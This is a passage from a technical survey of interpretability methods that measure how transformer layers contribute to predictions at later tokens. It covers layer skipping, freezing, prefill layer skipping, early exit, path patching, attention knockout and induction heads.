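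The match in depth is also looser in other models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* measured two of the transitions in the Qwen-2.5 family. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, layer outputs switched from pointing against the residual stream to pointing along it 56–73% of the way up, and the lens divergence fell below half its maximum 83–95% of the way up. Csordás and colleagues had found the first of these transitions at the same depth as the others. They looked for where the divergence starts to fall, which always comes before it halves, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. But these models may have a band of layers that do little for later tokens and whose readings are still far from the final prediction. Such layers could be computing something that higher layers use at the same position.

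### Which layers use the output directly

When a model skips layer 10, layer 30 may change because it reads layer 10's output, or because it reads something that layer 20 computed from it. Csordás and colleagues used a second test to isolate the direct links. They took the vectors from a normal run, subtracted layer $s$'s output from the input of one higher layer $l$, and recomputed only that layer:

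$$\tilde h_t^{l-1} = h_t^{l-1} - \Delta_t^s$$

The change goes no further, so whatever happens to layer $l$'s output is a direct effect. (The formula printed in their paper subtracts the whole residual stream at $s$, but their description makes clear that they mean the layer's contribution.)

In Llama 3.1 70B, most pairs of layers showed little effect on later tokens, but a few scattered pairs showed strong links. The linked layers were not always close together. Csordás and colleagues interpret these links as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, like induction heads. After a skip has revealed an effect on later tokens, this version of the test helps narrow down which higher layers to examine. It can miss a layer whose output reaches later tokens only after another layer has transformed it.

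*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test on Qwen3-8B. Its version of the direct test for "future" positions doesn't separate the two routes, because it also removes the layer's output at the positions where it measures the change. A large result could therefore come entirely from removing the layer's output at the measured token.

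Their other experiment does separate them for most of the reply. They skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt and restored it during decoding. Layers in the middle of the network had the largest effects on the reply, which differs somewhat from Llama, where the first half of the layers had strong effects. The first token of the reply must be treated separately, because the model predicts it at the last prompt token, where the layer is still skipped. It is also best to feed the original reply into both runs so that the text stays the same.

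### How far the result extends

The pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the instruction-tuned 70B model, all layers mattered somewhat more to later predictions, but the two halves of the network still differed sharply. The contrast was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Csordás and colleagues added the OLMo 2 family in the conference version of their paper.

Qwen 3 32B's late layers also had less effect on later predictions, but its early layers hardly used one another's output at earlier tokens. Information from earlier tokens seemed to be combined only from around layer 40, where the output of all the lower layers seemed to matter. The direct test found that a single layer moved most of this information. In a model like this, measuring an early layer's effect on only the next few layers would show almost nothing, even though a much higher layer uses its output.

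*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* repeated the split test on Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, the second half of the layers had much less influence on later tokens. Results were similar for versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, and when questions about everyday language replaced the GSM8K problems. As printed, the paper's method includes the split position among the measured positions, though this may be a slip in the notation. If the code did the same, every measurement would include the effect of skipping a layer at one token on that same token. Because the paper reports maximums, that effect could dominate the result.

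Csordás and colleagues also tested whether this work moves to higher layers on harder problems. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens. The average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of reasoning steps in a question. Curth and colleagues got a partly different result with their family stories. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original vector at one token and one layer at a time. As the chains of relations grew longer, models generally used more layers to bring the information together. The earlier studies had combined results across all the tokens of an answer, which could hide such a shift, whereas Curth and colleagues measured a single answer token.

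Another limit is that the language experiments mostly use short, self-contained problems. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) argues that single-turn tests like these leave out the sequential decisions a model makes as an agent, and reports that models use more layers as agent tasks go on. A layer that has no effect on later tokens in a word problem might therefore affect them in a long series of tool calls.

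In the widest repetition of this test, *From Words to Amino Acids* covered 26 protein models from seven families, using 40 protein sequences. Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, generate amino acids in order, so the paper used the same split test as for language. The other models fill in hidden amino acids and can attend in both directions, so the split into earlier and later tokens doesn't apply. For these, the researchers hid 15% of each sequence, skipped a layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect on predictions at hidden positions where the layer was still in place. This shows whether a layer's work at some positions contributes to predictions at others, regardless of their order.

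In most families, skipping early or middle layers had large effects on other positions in the sequence, while skipping late layers had small effects. This difference grew with model size in the ESM2 family, and in its 15-billion-parameter model, many layers in the second half had little effect on other positions. The difference didn't grow with size in ProGen3. The paper suggests this may be because ProGen3 has a sparse design, in which each token uses only part of each layer's weights.

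The exception was ESM3, whose earliest layers had the least effect on other positions and whose middle layers had the most. ESM3 handles both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Its internal vectors for the two were very similar through the first 60% of the layers and then diverged, so the early layers may mainly convert both kinds of input into a common form.

In ProGen2 models of medium size and up, the tuned lens's distance from the final prediction stayed fairly steady through the early layers and fell only later. Skipping those early layers had the largest effect on later positions, even though the distance curve would make them look like the least useful part of the network. They aren't necessarily lens-idle in the strict sense, because the lens's reading can change while its distance from the final prediction stays the same.

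### Choices that change the result

**What replaces the layer's output.** Skipping a layer also removes anything it adds in every text, and higher layers may rely on that constant part. The alternative is to replace the output by its average over many texts:

$$\tilde h_t^s = \tilde h_t^{s-1} + \overline{\Delta^s}$$

If skipping the layer has a large effect but this replacement has a small one, later tokens depend on the layer but not on anything it computed from this particular text.

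This distinction matters because of the first token. A skip from the start of the text up to a split always includes that token, so skipping a layer that creates the attention sink could disturb every later token for reasons unrelated to the content. This may account for some of the strong effects of early layers. Rerunning the test with the layer left in place at the first token is an easy way to check.

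In a related experiment, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's whole residual stream at a given layer with an average, rather than replacing just one layer's output. This shows how far into the network the answer still depends on that position. For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing any token's residual stream affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. This fits the split test because it suggests that most of the information later tokens use has reached them by then, but it doesn't show which layer wrote that information.

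Csordás and colleagues' skipping rule changes only the layer's output, so later tokens can still attend to the layer's keys and values at earlier tokens. Removing those keys and values too tests whether the model can do without the layer entirely at those tokens. Running both versions shows how much of the effect comes from the layer's output and how much from its keys and values. The difference matters in practice for methods such as POP, which skip layers during prefill to save computation.

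The effect of skipping a layer can be measured as the relative change in a higher layer's output or as the change in predictions. Relative change is calculated by dividing by the higher layer's normal output, so it can be large at a token where that layer normally adds almost nothing. Even a real change may not affect the prediction. Internal measures are therefore good for finding where an effect begins, but the decision to keep a layer should be based on predictions.

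Csordás and colleagues measured the change in predictions as a distance between probabilities because it gave clearer plots than KL divergence. The two measures can rank effects differently. If the probabilities of two possible tokens change from 50% each to 40% and 60%, the distance is 0.14 and the divergence is 0.02 nats. If they change from 99% and 1% to 99.99% and 0.01%, the distance is 0.014 and the divergence is 0.036 nats. A layer that rules out unlikely tokens at later positions would therefore look much less important by distance than by divergence.

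Neither measure shows whether the model can still finish a task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that only the first few seemed critical when models were scored by the likelihoods they assigned. When the models had to generate their answers, middle and deeper layers also proved necessary. These were ordinary ablations, so the loss may have come through either route. Still, the results are a reason to test full replies when a split test finds almost no effect.

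Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum effect rather than the average because a late layer might be needed only rarely, and an average over thousands of tokens would hide that. The maximum is also a stricter test of the claim that a layer does little, because if the largest effect is small, the layer did little at every later token they measured.

However, testing ten problems can't rule out uses of the layer that don't occur in them. If a layer matters to later tokens in 26% of problems, a random sample of ten has a 5% chance of including none of those problems. Measuring more tokens in the same ten problems helps less than it seems to, since they share the same subject and style. The sample also provides no evidence about other kinds of text, such as code or long documents.

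A large maximum is weaker evidence because it shows only that the layer mattered to at least one later token. That may be enough to reject the claim that the layer is idle, but it does not show how often the layer matters to later tokens or how large the typical effect is. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens measured, so comparing a test on all positions with one on only later positions is not quite fair. Comparing two layers on the same tokens avoids this problem.

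Csordás and colleagues found that the maximum effect can be misleading. After they trained Llama 3.2 3B further on arithmetic, the largest effects on later tokens suggested that the model was using much more of its depth, but in individual examples the change was mostly marginal and involved only the last one or two tokens before the answer. In their skipping experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead averaged each layer's output over positions before comparing the two runs, so opposite changes at different tokens can cancel out. It is safer to compute the effect at each token first and then report the average, a high percentile and the maximum.

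### What a large effect in an early layer means

If skipping layer 5 at earlier tokens badly damages later predictions, then later tokens depend on the layer's output at those earlier tokens. But the layer may be just as important to the tokens where it runs. For instance, an early layer might combine the pieces of a long word into a representation of the whole word. The model needs that representation to predict the next token, and later tokens may also need it when they refer back to the word. Only the run that skips the layer at the measured token alone can show whether the layer has little effect on that token's own prediction.

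Tests of this kind also favor early layers. In an 80-layer model, 75 layers take in the output of layer 5, and each may compute something different when it is missing. Many of those changes end up in the keys and values that later tokens read. The measured damage then includes errors from layers whose input was unlike anything in training. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem. It also helps to add, as a control, a random vector with the same norm as the layer's output at the same tokens. If that does as much harm as the skip, the result may reflect how sensitive the higher layers are more than what layer 5 contributes.

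A small effect has its own ambiguity, since other layers may compensate for the missing one.

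## Running earlier tokens through only part of the model

To keep higher layers from compensating for a skipped layer, one can skip every layer above a chosen depth at once, again only at the earlier tokens. Repeating this at different depths shows how many layers the earlier tokens must pass through to provide the information needed at later tokens.

With a cutoff at layer $k$, an earlier token at position $j$ keeps the vector it had after that layer:

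$$\tilde h_j^l = h_j^k \quad \text{for } j < t,\; l > k$$

The layers above $k$ still compute keys and values at $j$ with their own matrices, but they all use $h_j^k$ as input. Layer $k+1$ normally uses that vector anyway, so its keys and values stay the same and the first changes appear in layer $k+2$. A cutoff at $k = L-1$ removes only the last layer's output at $j$, so it should leave later tokens unchanged.

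Comparing a cutoff at $l-1$ with a cutoff at $l$ narrows the same test to a single layer $l$. The two runs differ only in whether the higher layers compute keys and values from a vector that includes $\Delta_j^l$. The comparison measures the effect of what later tokens read directly from the layer's output, but not of what higher layers at $j$ would have computed from it.

### Freezing, noise and swapped states

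In 2024, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran an early version of this test, which they called freezing, on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Llama 2, Mistral and Yi answered questions about the capitals of 194 countries about as well as normal when the hidden states of earlier tokens stopped changing halfway up the model. The same was true of Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, when it added single-digit numbers.

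Earlier tokens had to go through more layers on tasks with longer texts. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a given paragraph, Llama 2 matched its normal score only when they went through about 20 of its 32 layers, and Yi needed 25. Mistral was the exception and needed 30.

In a second experiment, they replaced the earlier tokens' vectors at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same norm, or shuffled the entries of each vector, and let the higher layers run as usual. This was harmless only at greater depths, in the top 30% of the layers on the capitals questions and the top 10% on arithmetic. On SQuAD, Llama 2 recovered its normal score at 25 to 27 layers, while Mistral and Yi never fully did.

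Freezing keeps everything a token has gathered up to layer $k$ and removes only what higher layers would have added, while noise destroys the earlier content too. If freezing is harmless from layer 16 but noise is harmful until about layer 29, as in the arithmetic experiment, then later tokens still use information from the earlier ones between those depths, but that information was already there by layer 16. In such a model, layer 20 adds little to earlier tokens that later ones use, even though layers above it still read those tokens.

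Noise can also lower accuracy even when later tokens don't need the content it removes. Random keys may draw attention away from useful tokens, and noise at the first token destroys the attention sink. A drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that later tokens needed that content.

In a third experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used a vector from another prompt instead of a random one. They replaced the vector for "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the one for "France". Making the replacement up to about two-thirds of the way through the layers changed the answer to "Paris". When they made it in later layers, the models still answered "Rome", so information about the country had already reached the token producing the answer.

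They also tried skipping the attention blocks above layer $k$. On three of the four tasks this had about the same effect as shuffling, but on arithmetic the scores fell to chance level at every depth. The drop on arithmetic isn't necessarily due to losing information from earlier tokens, since skipping attention also removes what a token reads from its own position.

In all these experiments, the earlier tokens included the ones the model had just generated. The results for long summaries therefore mix the effect of running the prompt through fewer layers with that of doing the same to the reply.

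### Skipping upper layers for the prompt only

POP, a method from He and colleagues, speeds up prompt processing by skipping layers during prefill. They first estimated how much each layer matters for processing the prompt and, separately, for generating the reply. They multiplied each layer's output by a number $g$, normally 1, with separate values for prompt tokens and reply tokens. They then used the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ to estimate the damage from setting $g$ to zero.

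In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, most layers mattered more for the reply than for the prompt. The difference was largest in the top layers, which had almost no importance for the prompt and the most for the reply. This estimate needs little compute because one forward and backward pass per text covers every layer. But it extrapolates from tiny changes around $g = 1$, so it may miss a layer that can be weakened slightly with little harm but can't be removed.

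He and colleagues then skipped roughly the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one. The skipped layers still computed keys and values, so this is freezing applied only to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the GSM8K math problems fell from 79.7% to 77.3%. With ShortGPT, which removes layers for all tokens, removing only a quarter of the layers reduced the score to 0.4%.

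That contrast suggests that the upper layers mainly contribute to the current prediction. But the comparison is imperfect, because ShortGPT chooses layers by the similarity of their hidden states and may remove different ones. The results also depend on how the task is scored. On MMLU, where the model only has to rank given answers, the ShortGPT version still scored 65.8%, against 68.3% for the full model.

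Cutting short the last prompt token as well gives a closer comparison. That token also has to predict the first token of the reply. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this change lowered the GSM8K score from 80.2% to 77.3%, and the score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, from 63.1 to 11.5. HotpotQA answers are usually only a few words long, so a bad first token probably spoils much of the answer.

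The depth at which prompt tokens can stop depends on the task. He and colleagues varied the share of layers skipped in the same model:

| Layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 20% | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| 33% | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 38.5 | 5.5 |

With half the layers skipped, the math score is 3 points lower, but the HotpotQA score is nearly halved. Someone who tested only math problems would conclude that the layers between 50% and 60% of the way up do almost nothing for later tokens.

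Which layers the model skips also matters. Skipping the first third instead of the last reduced both scores to almost zero. Skipping every third layer gave scores of 56.5% on GSM8K and 6.8 on HotpotQA.

### Removing the upper keys and values as well

Freezing leaves the keys and values in place. When He and colleagues also removed the skipped layers' keys and values for every prompt token before the last, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.2 on HotpotQA. The upper layers at the end of the prompt and in the reply still needed to attend to the earlier tokens, even though they did not need most of what the upper layers would have added to those tokens. Some of the drop in scores may also come from losing the attention sink, because this version removed the first token's keys and values.

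*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to work without these keys and values, by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 178,500 instruction examples. In this method, SPEED, prompt tokens go through only the first $K$ layers, and the layers above can't attend to them. With $K = 24$ of 32 layers, the average benchmark score was 49.1, compared with 51.4 for a model trained the same way with full attention. Letting the upper layers attend to just the start-of-text marker raised the score to 51.2. That marker carries no information about the prompt, so most of the drop came from the lack of an attention sink.

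Stopping at 16 layers lowered scores more, even with the marker. The average fell to 45.4. Reasoning fell from 57.8 to 44.0, while code fell only from 74.6 to 71.0. Oh and colleagues found that mathematics and instruction-following were more sensitive to the cutoff than code.

These results show that a model can learn to work without the upper-layer keys and values for the prompt. The original model may still have relied on them, because fine-tuning may have moved some of the computation to lower layers. Studying an existing model requires applying the cutoff without retraining.

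A further variant of SPEED also stopped reply tokens from attending to one another in the upper layers, and the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. So, at least in this fine-tuned model, what the upper layers compute at one reply token helps with later ones. Tests that change only the prompt miss this effect.

### The same middle layer used in two ways

*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares stopping early at prompt tokens with stopping early at the token from which the model makes its prediction, using five hybrid models with 30 to 320 billion parameters. A hybrid model uses ordinary attention in only some layers. Its other layers are recurrent and fold each token into a fixed-size state instead of storing separate keys and values.

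Ma and colleagues ran every prompt token except the last through only the first 63–89% of the model's layers, depending on the model. They then computed the keys, values and recurrent states of all higher layers from the resulting vector. The last prompt token and the reply still went through every layer. Without any training, this changed the next-token predictions by 0.03–0.09 nats per token. When they instead used the logit lens to decode the vector at the same depth directly into a next-token prediction, the result differed from the model's real prediction by 6.8–11.1 nats.

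So a vector can already contain nearly everything later tokens will use from it while being far from a readable prediction at its own position. A layer above that depth may change the lens reading a lot but do very little for later tokens.

But the size of this gap is misleading. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a uniform guess is at most 12.4 nats from the true prediction, so the worst of these readings are close to guessing. This is partly because the output matrix can't properly decode middle-layer vectors. *FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after additional training that taught the output matrix to decode several layers. The middle layers' predictions improved a lot, while the last layer's hardly changed. A tuned lens would probably narrow the gap too.

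Ma and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison doesn't use a lens. In each passage of web text, they treated about 3,500 tokens as the prompt and the next 256 as the reply. They skipped a layer's output at only the prompt tokens or only the reply tokens, and kept its keys, values or recurrent state at the prompt tokens. The single-layer skips in Llama 3.1 70B had similarly separated earlier tokens from later ones.

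Skipping a layer for the prompt usually did less damage, although it affected many more tokens:

| Model | Layers where the prompt-only skip did less damage |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 16 of 16 tested |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 16 of 17 tested |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 18 of 22 tested |
| Kimi-Linear | 23 of 26 below the last |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, an ordinary transformer | 34 of 35 below the last |

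All the exceptions in these models were in the first quarter of the layers. In a fifth hybrid, the 45-layer GLM-5.3-Flash, the prompt-only skip did less damage at all seven tested layers from layer 24 up, but more damage below that. In Qwen3-8B-Base, skipping the last layer for the prompt changed nothing, as the architecture requires.

In the upper layers of the hybrids, the reply-only skip did between 5 and 96 times as much damage as the prompt-only skip. This isn't the ratio of own-token to later-token effects, because the reply-only skip disturbs both. At the hundredth reply token, for example, it removes the layer's output at that token and at the 99 reply tokens before it.

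The exceptions in the early layers are informative for the same reason. If removing a layer's output at prompt tokens does more harm than removing it throughout the reply, the layer probably affects later tokens more than it affects the current prediction. Lens readings are most likely to miss the contribution of these layers.

Ma and colleagues also trained copies of the components that write the keys, values and recurrent states to work better from the shallower vector. The upper layers' attention keys and values still mostly differed from the originals, with squared errors of 2–79% of their normal size beyond the first upper attention layer, but predictions moved by only 0.004–0.032 nats. Measuring how much a layer changes the stored keys and values would therefore greatly overstate how much later tokens depend on it.

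### What goes missing when a token stops early

Early exit speeds up generation by stopping each token at the first layer where its prediction seems settled. This treats the layers above as idle for that token. But the next token may need to go through some of those layers, and they will have no keys and values for the token that stopped.

Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, measured how much this problem costs. Using Llama 3.2 1B with a trained exit layer on GSM8K, they found for each token the shallowest exit that gave the same next token as the full model. Stopping there could make generation up to 3.3 times faster, with a 6% drop in accuracy, but only if the missing keys and values cost nothing to restore. They describe four common ways to handle them:

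- **Recomputing.** When a later token needs the missing layers, the model runs the stopped token through them. This saves little computation over a long reply.
- **Ordering the exits.** No token may go deeper than the tokens before it. The keys and values are then always available, but many tokens have to run through more layers than their own predictions need.
- **Copying the state.** Every skipped layer computes keys and values from the vector at the exit. This is the same as freezing, with a separate cutoff for each token.
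- **Masking.** The skipped layers ignore the stopped token. To reach the same accuracy, the model then has to run more layers.

Xie and colleagues instead saved the stopped token's vector and combined it with the next token's computation whenever that token went deeper. On long texts, this gave better predictions than the alternatives they tried.

In practice, copying the state is an approximation, and how much accuracy it loses varies with the model and the text. If the higher layers did nothing for later tokens, copying would lose no accuracy.

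### Failures that hardly change the average

Ma and colleagues tested copying separately from average loss. They hid a record containing a random identifier in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of web text, then asked the model for the identifier. GLM-5.3-Flash copied 595 of 600 identifiers correctly. When prompt tokens went through only 27 of its 45 layers, average loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.045 nats per token, but the model copied only 269 identifiers correctly.

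With 31 layers, the average loss was 0.035 nats above normal and the model copied 530 identifiers correctly. The four extra layers nearly doubled the number of correct copies but reduced the average loss by only 0.010 nats, so they seem to do almost nothing at prompt tokens if judged by average loss alone.

This doesn't show up in the average because few tokens in ordinary text depend on exact details from much earlier in the text. The copying test is also stricter, since an identifier is correct only if every token is right. If an identifier has 25 tokens and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, it copies the whole identifier about 47% of the time ($0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$).

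The failure was much rarer in the other four hybrids at the depths Ma and colleagues chose for them. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, for instance, copied 1,498 identifiers with a shortened prompt pass and 1,500 with a full one. Four smaller models, including Qwen3-8B-Base, scored within 2% of normal on short questions when prompt tokens stopped at 50–75% of the layers. Their scores fell most on finding a fact in a long text.

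With a cutoff at 22 of Qwen3-8B-Base's 36 layers, training the copied key and value components recovered that loss. The information was therefore probably present at the cutoff, but in a form that the higher layers' original key and value matrices couldn't use. A failed freezing test doesn't show whether a layer adds new information or converts existing information into a form later tokens can use.

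Johnston and Smith (*RidgeFill*, 2026) tried to correct the form without training the model. For each upper layer, they fitted a linear map that estimates the layer's normal input from the vector at the cutoff. The layer then computed its keys and values from this estimate. They used the maps only for earlier tokens and ran the last 4,096 tokens of each prompt through the whole model.

Johnston and Smith compared this with plain freezing in Qwen3-8B, with a cutoff at 13 of 36 layers. They measured the average loss on tokens that the model couldn't copy from earlier text, and the fitted maps did slightly worse than freezing, by 0.019 nats. But when they asked for facts hidden in the part of the prompt that had skipped the upper layers, the model found 93.7% of them with the maps and only 44.0% with freezing. Judging by average loss alone would have slightly favored freezing and missed how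 much worse it was at retrieval.

A more sensitive measure is the loss on tokens whose prediction depends on distant text. Johnston and Smith selected tokens whose loss rose by more than 2 nats when the model had access to only the last 4,096 tokens. In both of the Qwen models they used for this comparison, the fitted maps raised the average loss by less than 0.05 nats but raised the loss on the selected tokens by more than 1 nat. They also tested the POP method on Llama 3.1 8B, which found 94.1% of the hidden facts with POP and 99.8% when run in full.

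The damage from a cutoff can also overstate how much later tokens need the skipped layers, because bad keys can attract attention to the wrong tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B with a cutoff at 12 of 32 layers, the fitted maps raised the loss more than removing the upper keys and values did in 32 of the 36 documents with at least 64,000 tokens. In the worst one, a long piece of source code, the maps raised the loss by 8.19 nats per token, while removing the keys and values raised it by 0.74.

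Johnston and Smith traced the error by restoring the correct keys, values, or both. In the Llama model, restoring the keys removed 97% of the added loss. Rescaling the keys removed half, so much of the problem was their size. In Qwen3-8B, restoring only the keys more than tripled the added loss, but restoring both removed 99% of it. Changing only the keys or only the values can be misleading, because a model may depend on the two matching.

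The work of the skipped layers can also be concentrated at a few tokens. Johnston and Smith ran all the layers on the 10% of prompt tokens that received the most attention from the prompt's last 64 tokens. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's retrieval score from 49.4% to 99.5%, about the same as the full model's. In a comparison on shorter prompts, choosing the same number of tokens at random gave a score about 30 points lower. Qwen3.5-9B also recovered fully, but Qwen3-8B's score fell from 93.7% to 89.9%, which Johnston and Smith could not explain.

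## Finding which later tokens read a layer's work

Skipping a layer at earlier tokens can show that a later prediction depends on what the layer wrote there. It doesn't show which of those tokens holds the useful part of the layer's output, which later token attends to it, or in which higher layer that happens. To find out, one can patch the layer's output at a single position, then limit the change to particular keys or values, and then block attention between chosen positions until the effect disappears.

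### Tracing one output step by step

Start with two prompts of equal length that call for different answers, such as two stories in which the soup is hot or cold and someone later tastes it. Run the model on the second prompt and save the output of layer $l$ at position $j$. Then run it on the first prompt with the saved output, $\tilde\Delta_j^l$, in place of the normal one:

$$\tilde h_j^l = h_j^{l-1} + \tilde\Delta_j^l$$

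The higher layers run as usual. If a later prediction shifts towards the second prompt's answer, it depends on something the layer wrote at $j$. Repeating this for each position shows which positions hold the information that the prediction uses.

Unlike a skip, a patch keeps the part of the layer's output that is the same in every text. But it detects only information that differs between the two prompts. If the layer does the same work in both, the patch changes nothing and the layer appears to do nothing.

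The patched output can still reach the later token through many higher layers. *Path patching* limits the change to one route. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) explains that an ordinary patch also alters every component downstream, so it can't show which of them the behavior depends on directly.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method for single attention heads. The researchers patched one head, held all other heads at their normal outputs, and let the model recompute its feed-forward blocks and normalisation. They saved the resulting keys, queries or values of a chosen head in a higher layer. In a final run, they inserted only those saved vectors and measured the change in the logits.

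For a whole layer, the simplest version changes only the key at $j$ in one higher layer $m$:

$$\tilde k_j^m = W_K^m\,\text{Norm}\big(h_j^{m-1} - \Delta_j^l + \tilde\Delta_j^l\big)$$

Only positions after $j$ use the new key, so the residual stream at $j$ doesn't change. The same formula with $W_V^m$ gives the new value. In their direct test, Csordás and colleagues changed a higher layer's whole input in a similar way, but they didn't separate keys from values.

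This version covers only what layer $m$ takes directly from layer $l$. Recomputing the feed-forward blocks between them adds the routes through those blocks. If the later token responds only in the second version, some block in between has to transform layer $l$'s output before later tokens can use it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes.

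The last step, attention knockout, sets the score between the query at $t'$ and the key at $j$ to minus infinity in chosen layers, so that $t'$ gives $j$ no weight. Blocking attention usually changes the prediction even without a patch, so the patched run should be compared with an unpatched run that has the same links blocked. If the two predictions are the same, the patched information no longer reaches $t'$.

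| Step | What you change | What stays as in the normal run | What the model recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one position | Layer $l$'s output at $j$ | All positions before $j$, and the other positions up to layer $l$ | Higher layers at $j$ and at every later position |
| Patch one route | The key or value at $j$ in layer $m$ | The residual stream at $j$, and the queries in layer $m$ | Attention to $j$ in layer $m$, and everything that depends on it |
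| Block attention | The link from $t'$ to $j$ in chosen layers | The residual stream at $j$, and which other links are open | The remaining attention weights at $t'$, and everything that depends on them |

Blocking a single layer often has little effect because neighboring layers can read the same information. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) therefore blocked a growing range of layers in a model that changes language when the prompt contains certain trigger tokens. It did this by setting those tokens' stored keys and values to zero. Blocking only the top layers had no effect. As the range grew downwards, the language switch weakened gradually until layer 17, by which point later positions had normally read the information needed for the switch.

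### What freezing the attention weights separates

A patch can change a head's output in two ways. Later tokens may receive different content from position $j$, or they may attend to different positions. With $\alpha$ and $v$ for a head's normal weights and values, and tildes for the patched run, the change in the weighted sum splits exactly:

$$\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i \tilde v_i - \sum_i \alpha_i v_i = \sum_i \alpha_i(\tilde v_i - v_i) + \sum_i (\tilde\alpha_i - \alpha_i)\,\tilde v_i$$

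The first term is the change in what the head reads, and the second is the change in how much it attends to each token. Freezing the attention patterns removes the second term by reusing the attention weights from the normal run.

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to $j$, whose value is 1, and the rest to tokens with value 0. Its output is 0.8. A patch changes the value at $j$ to −1 and also changes the key, so the attention weight on $j$ falls to 10%. The output is now −0.1. With the attention weights frozen, it would be −0.8. The ordinary patch would understate how much the head's normal output depends on the content at $j$, because it also reduces the head's attention to $j$.

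If a layer's output matters only because it helps later tokens attend to the right position, freezing the attention weights hides its effect entirely.

### Induction heads: a record that helps later tokens find a word

Induction is the clearest example of such an output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token last time, and makes that token more likely to come next. In the sequence "plum desk frog plum", it works like this:

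1. In a lower layer, a *previous-token head* at "desk" attends one position back and adds a record that the preceding token was "plum".
2. In a higher layer, the key at "desk" contains this record. The query at the second "plum" matches it, so the induction head there attends to "desk".
3. The value at "desk" contains the identity of "desk" itself. The induction head copies it to the second "plum" and raises the probability of "desk".

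The lower layer therefore contributes through the key. If we patch the record at "desk" to name another word, changing only the keys should remove the prediction, while changing only the values should leave it unchanged.

Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to remove a head. A full ablation removes everything the head contributes, while a pattern-preserving ablation keeps its effect on the attention weights of later heads. They mainly report pattern-preserving ablations, which work well for the induction head but would not detect the previous-token head's part in induction.

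They also published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who tested both heads in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the performance that would be lost by removing the head. For the induction head, an idealised rule that attends to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

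A lens at "desk" should show little of this. Scherlis found that the previous-token head copies the preceding word into a new part of the residual stream, and that the induction head's query and key matrices translate it back into the usual form. The unembedding probably reads that new part weakly. But in ordinary text the preceding word often helps predict the next one, so a tuned lens may detect some information about the copied word. The rest of the layer may also change the lens reading for unrelated reasons.

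A lower layer can also support the same behavior by writing at the token that makes the prediction. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this second mechanism in GPT-2, in which a lower head at the second "plum" looks up the position of the first one and stores it. The induction head uses the stored position in its query, shifted forward by one, to find "desk". Skipping the lower layer only at earlier tokens would leave this mechanism intact.

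In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads took away almost all the advantage that the 500th token of a text has over the 50th in being easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues had no such removals for their largest models. More recent work supplies some:

- Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing even a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered scores on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, close to random guessing.
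- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller ones fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, and the largest got much worse. Zeroing as many other heads made little difference.
- *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removed 100 induction heads from 7- to 9-billion-parameter models, including Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Where a model had a strong tendency to repeat the token that came next last time, this usually weakened it a lot. Removing 100 random heads strengthened that tendency in every case except base Gemma.

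These experiments remove the heads that read the record, so they don't show which layer wrote it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed previous-token heads instead. Accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing matched random heads slightly raised it. This is weak support because accuracy was so low to begin with.

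*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides more persuasive evidence. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, and the model continued the pattern. When they removed its previous-token heads, it returned almost completely to ordinary addition. Several of those heads are in layers 29 to 38 of a 42-layer model, so even fairly high layers can write something that later tokens need.

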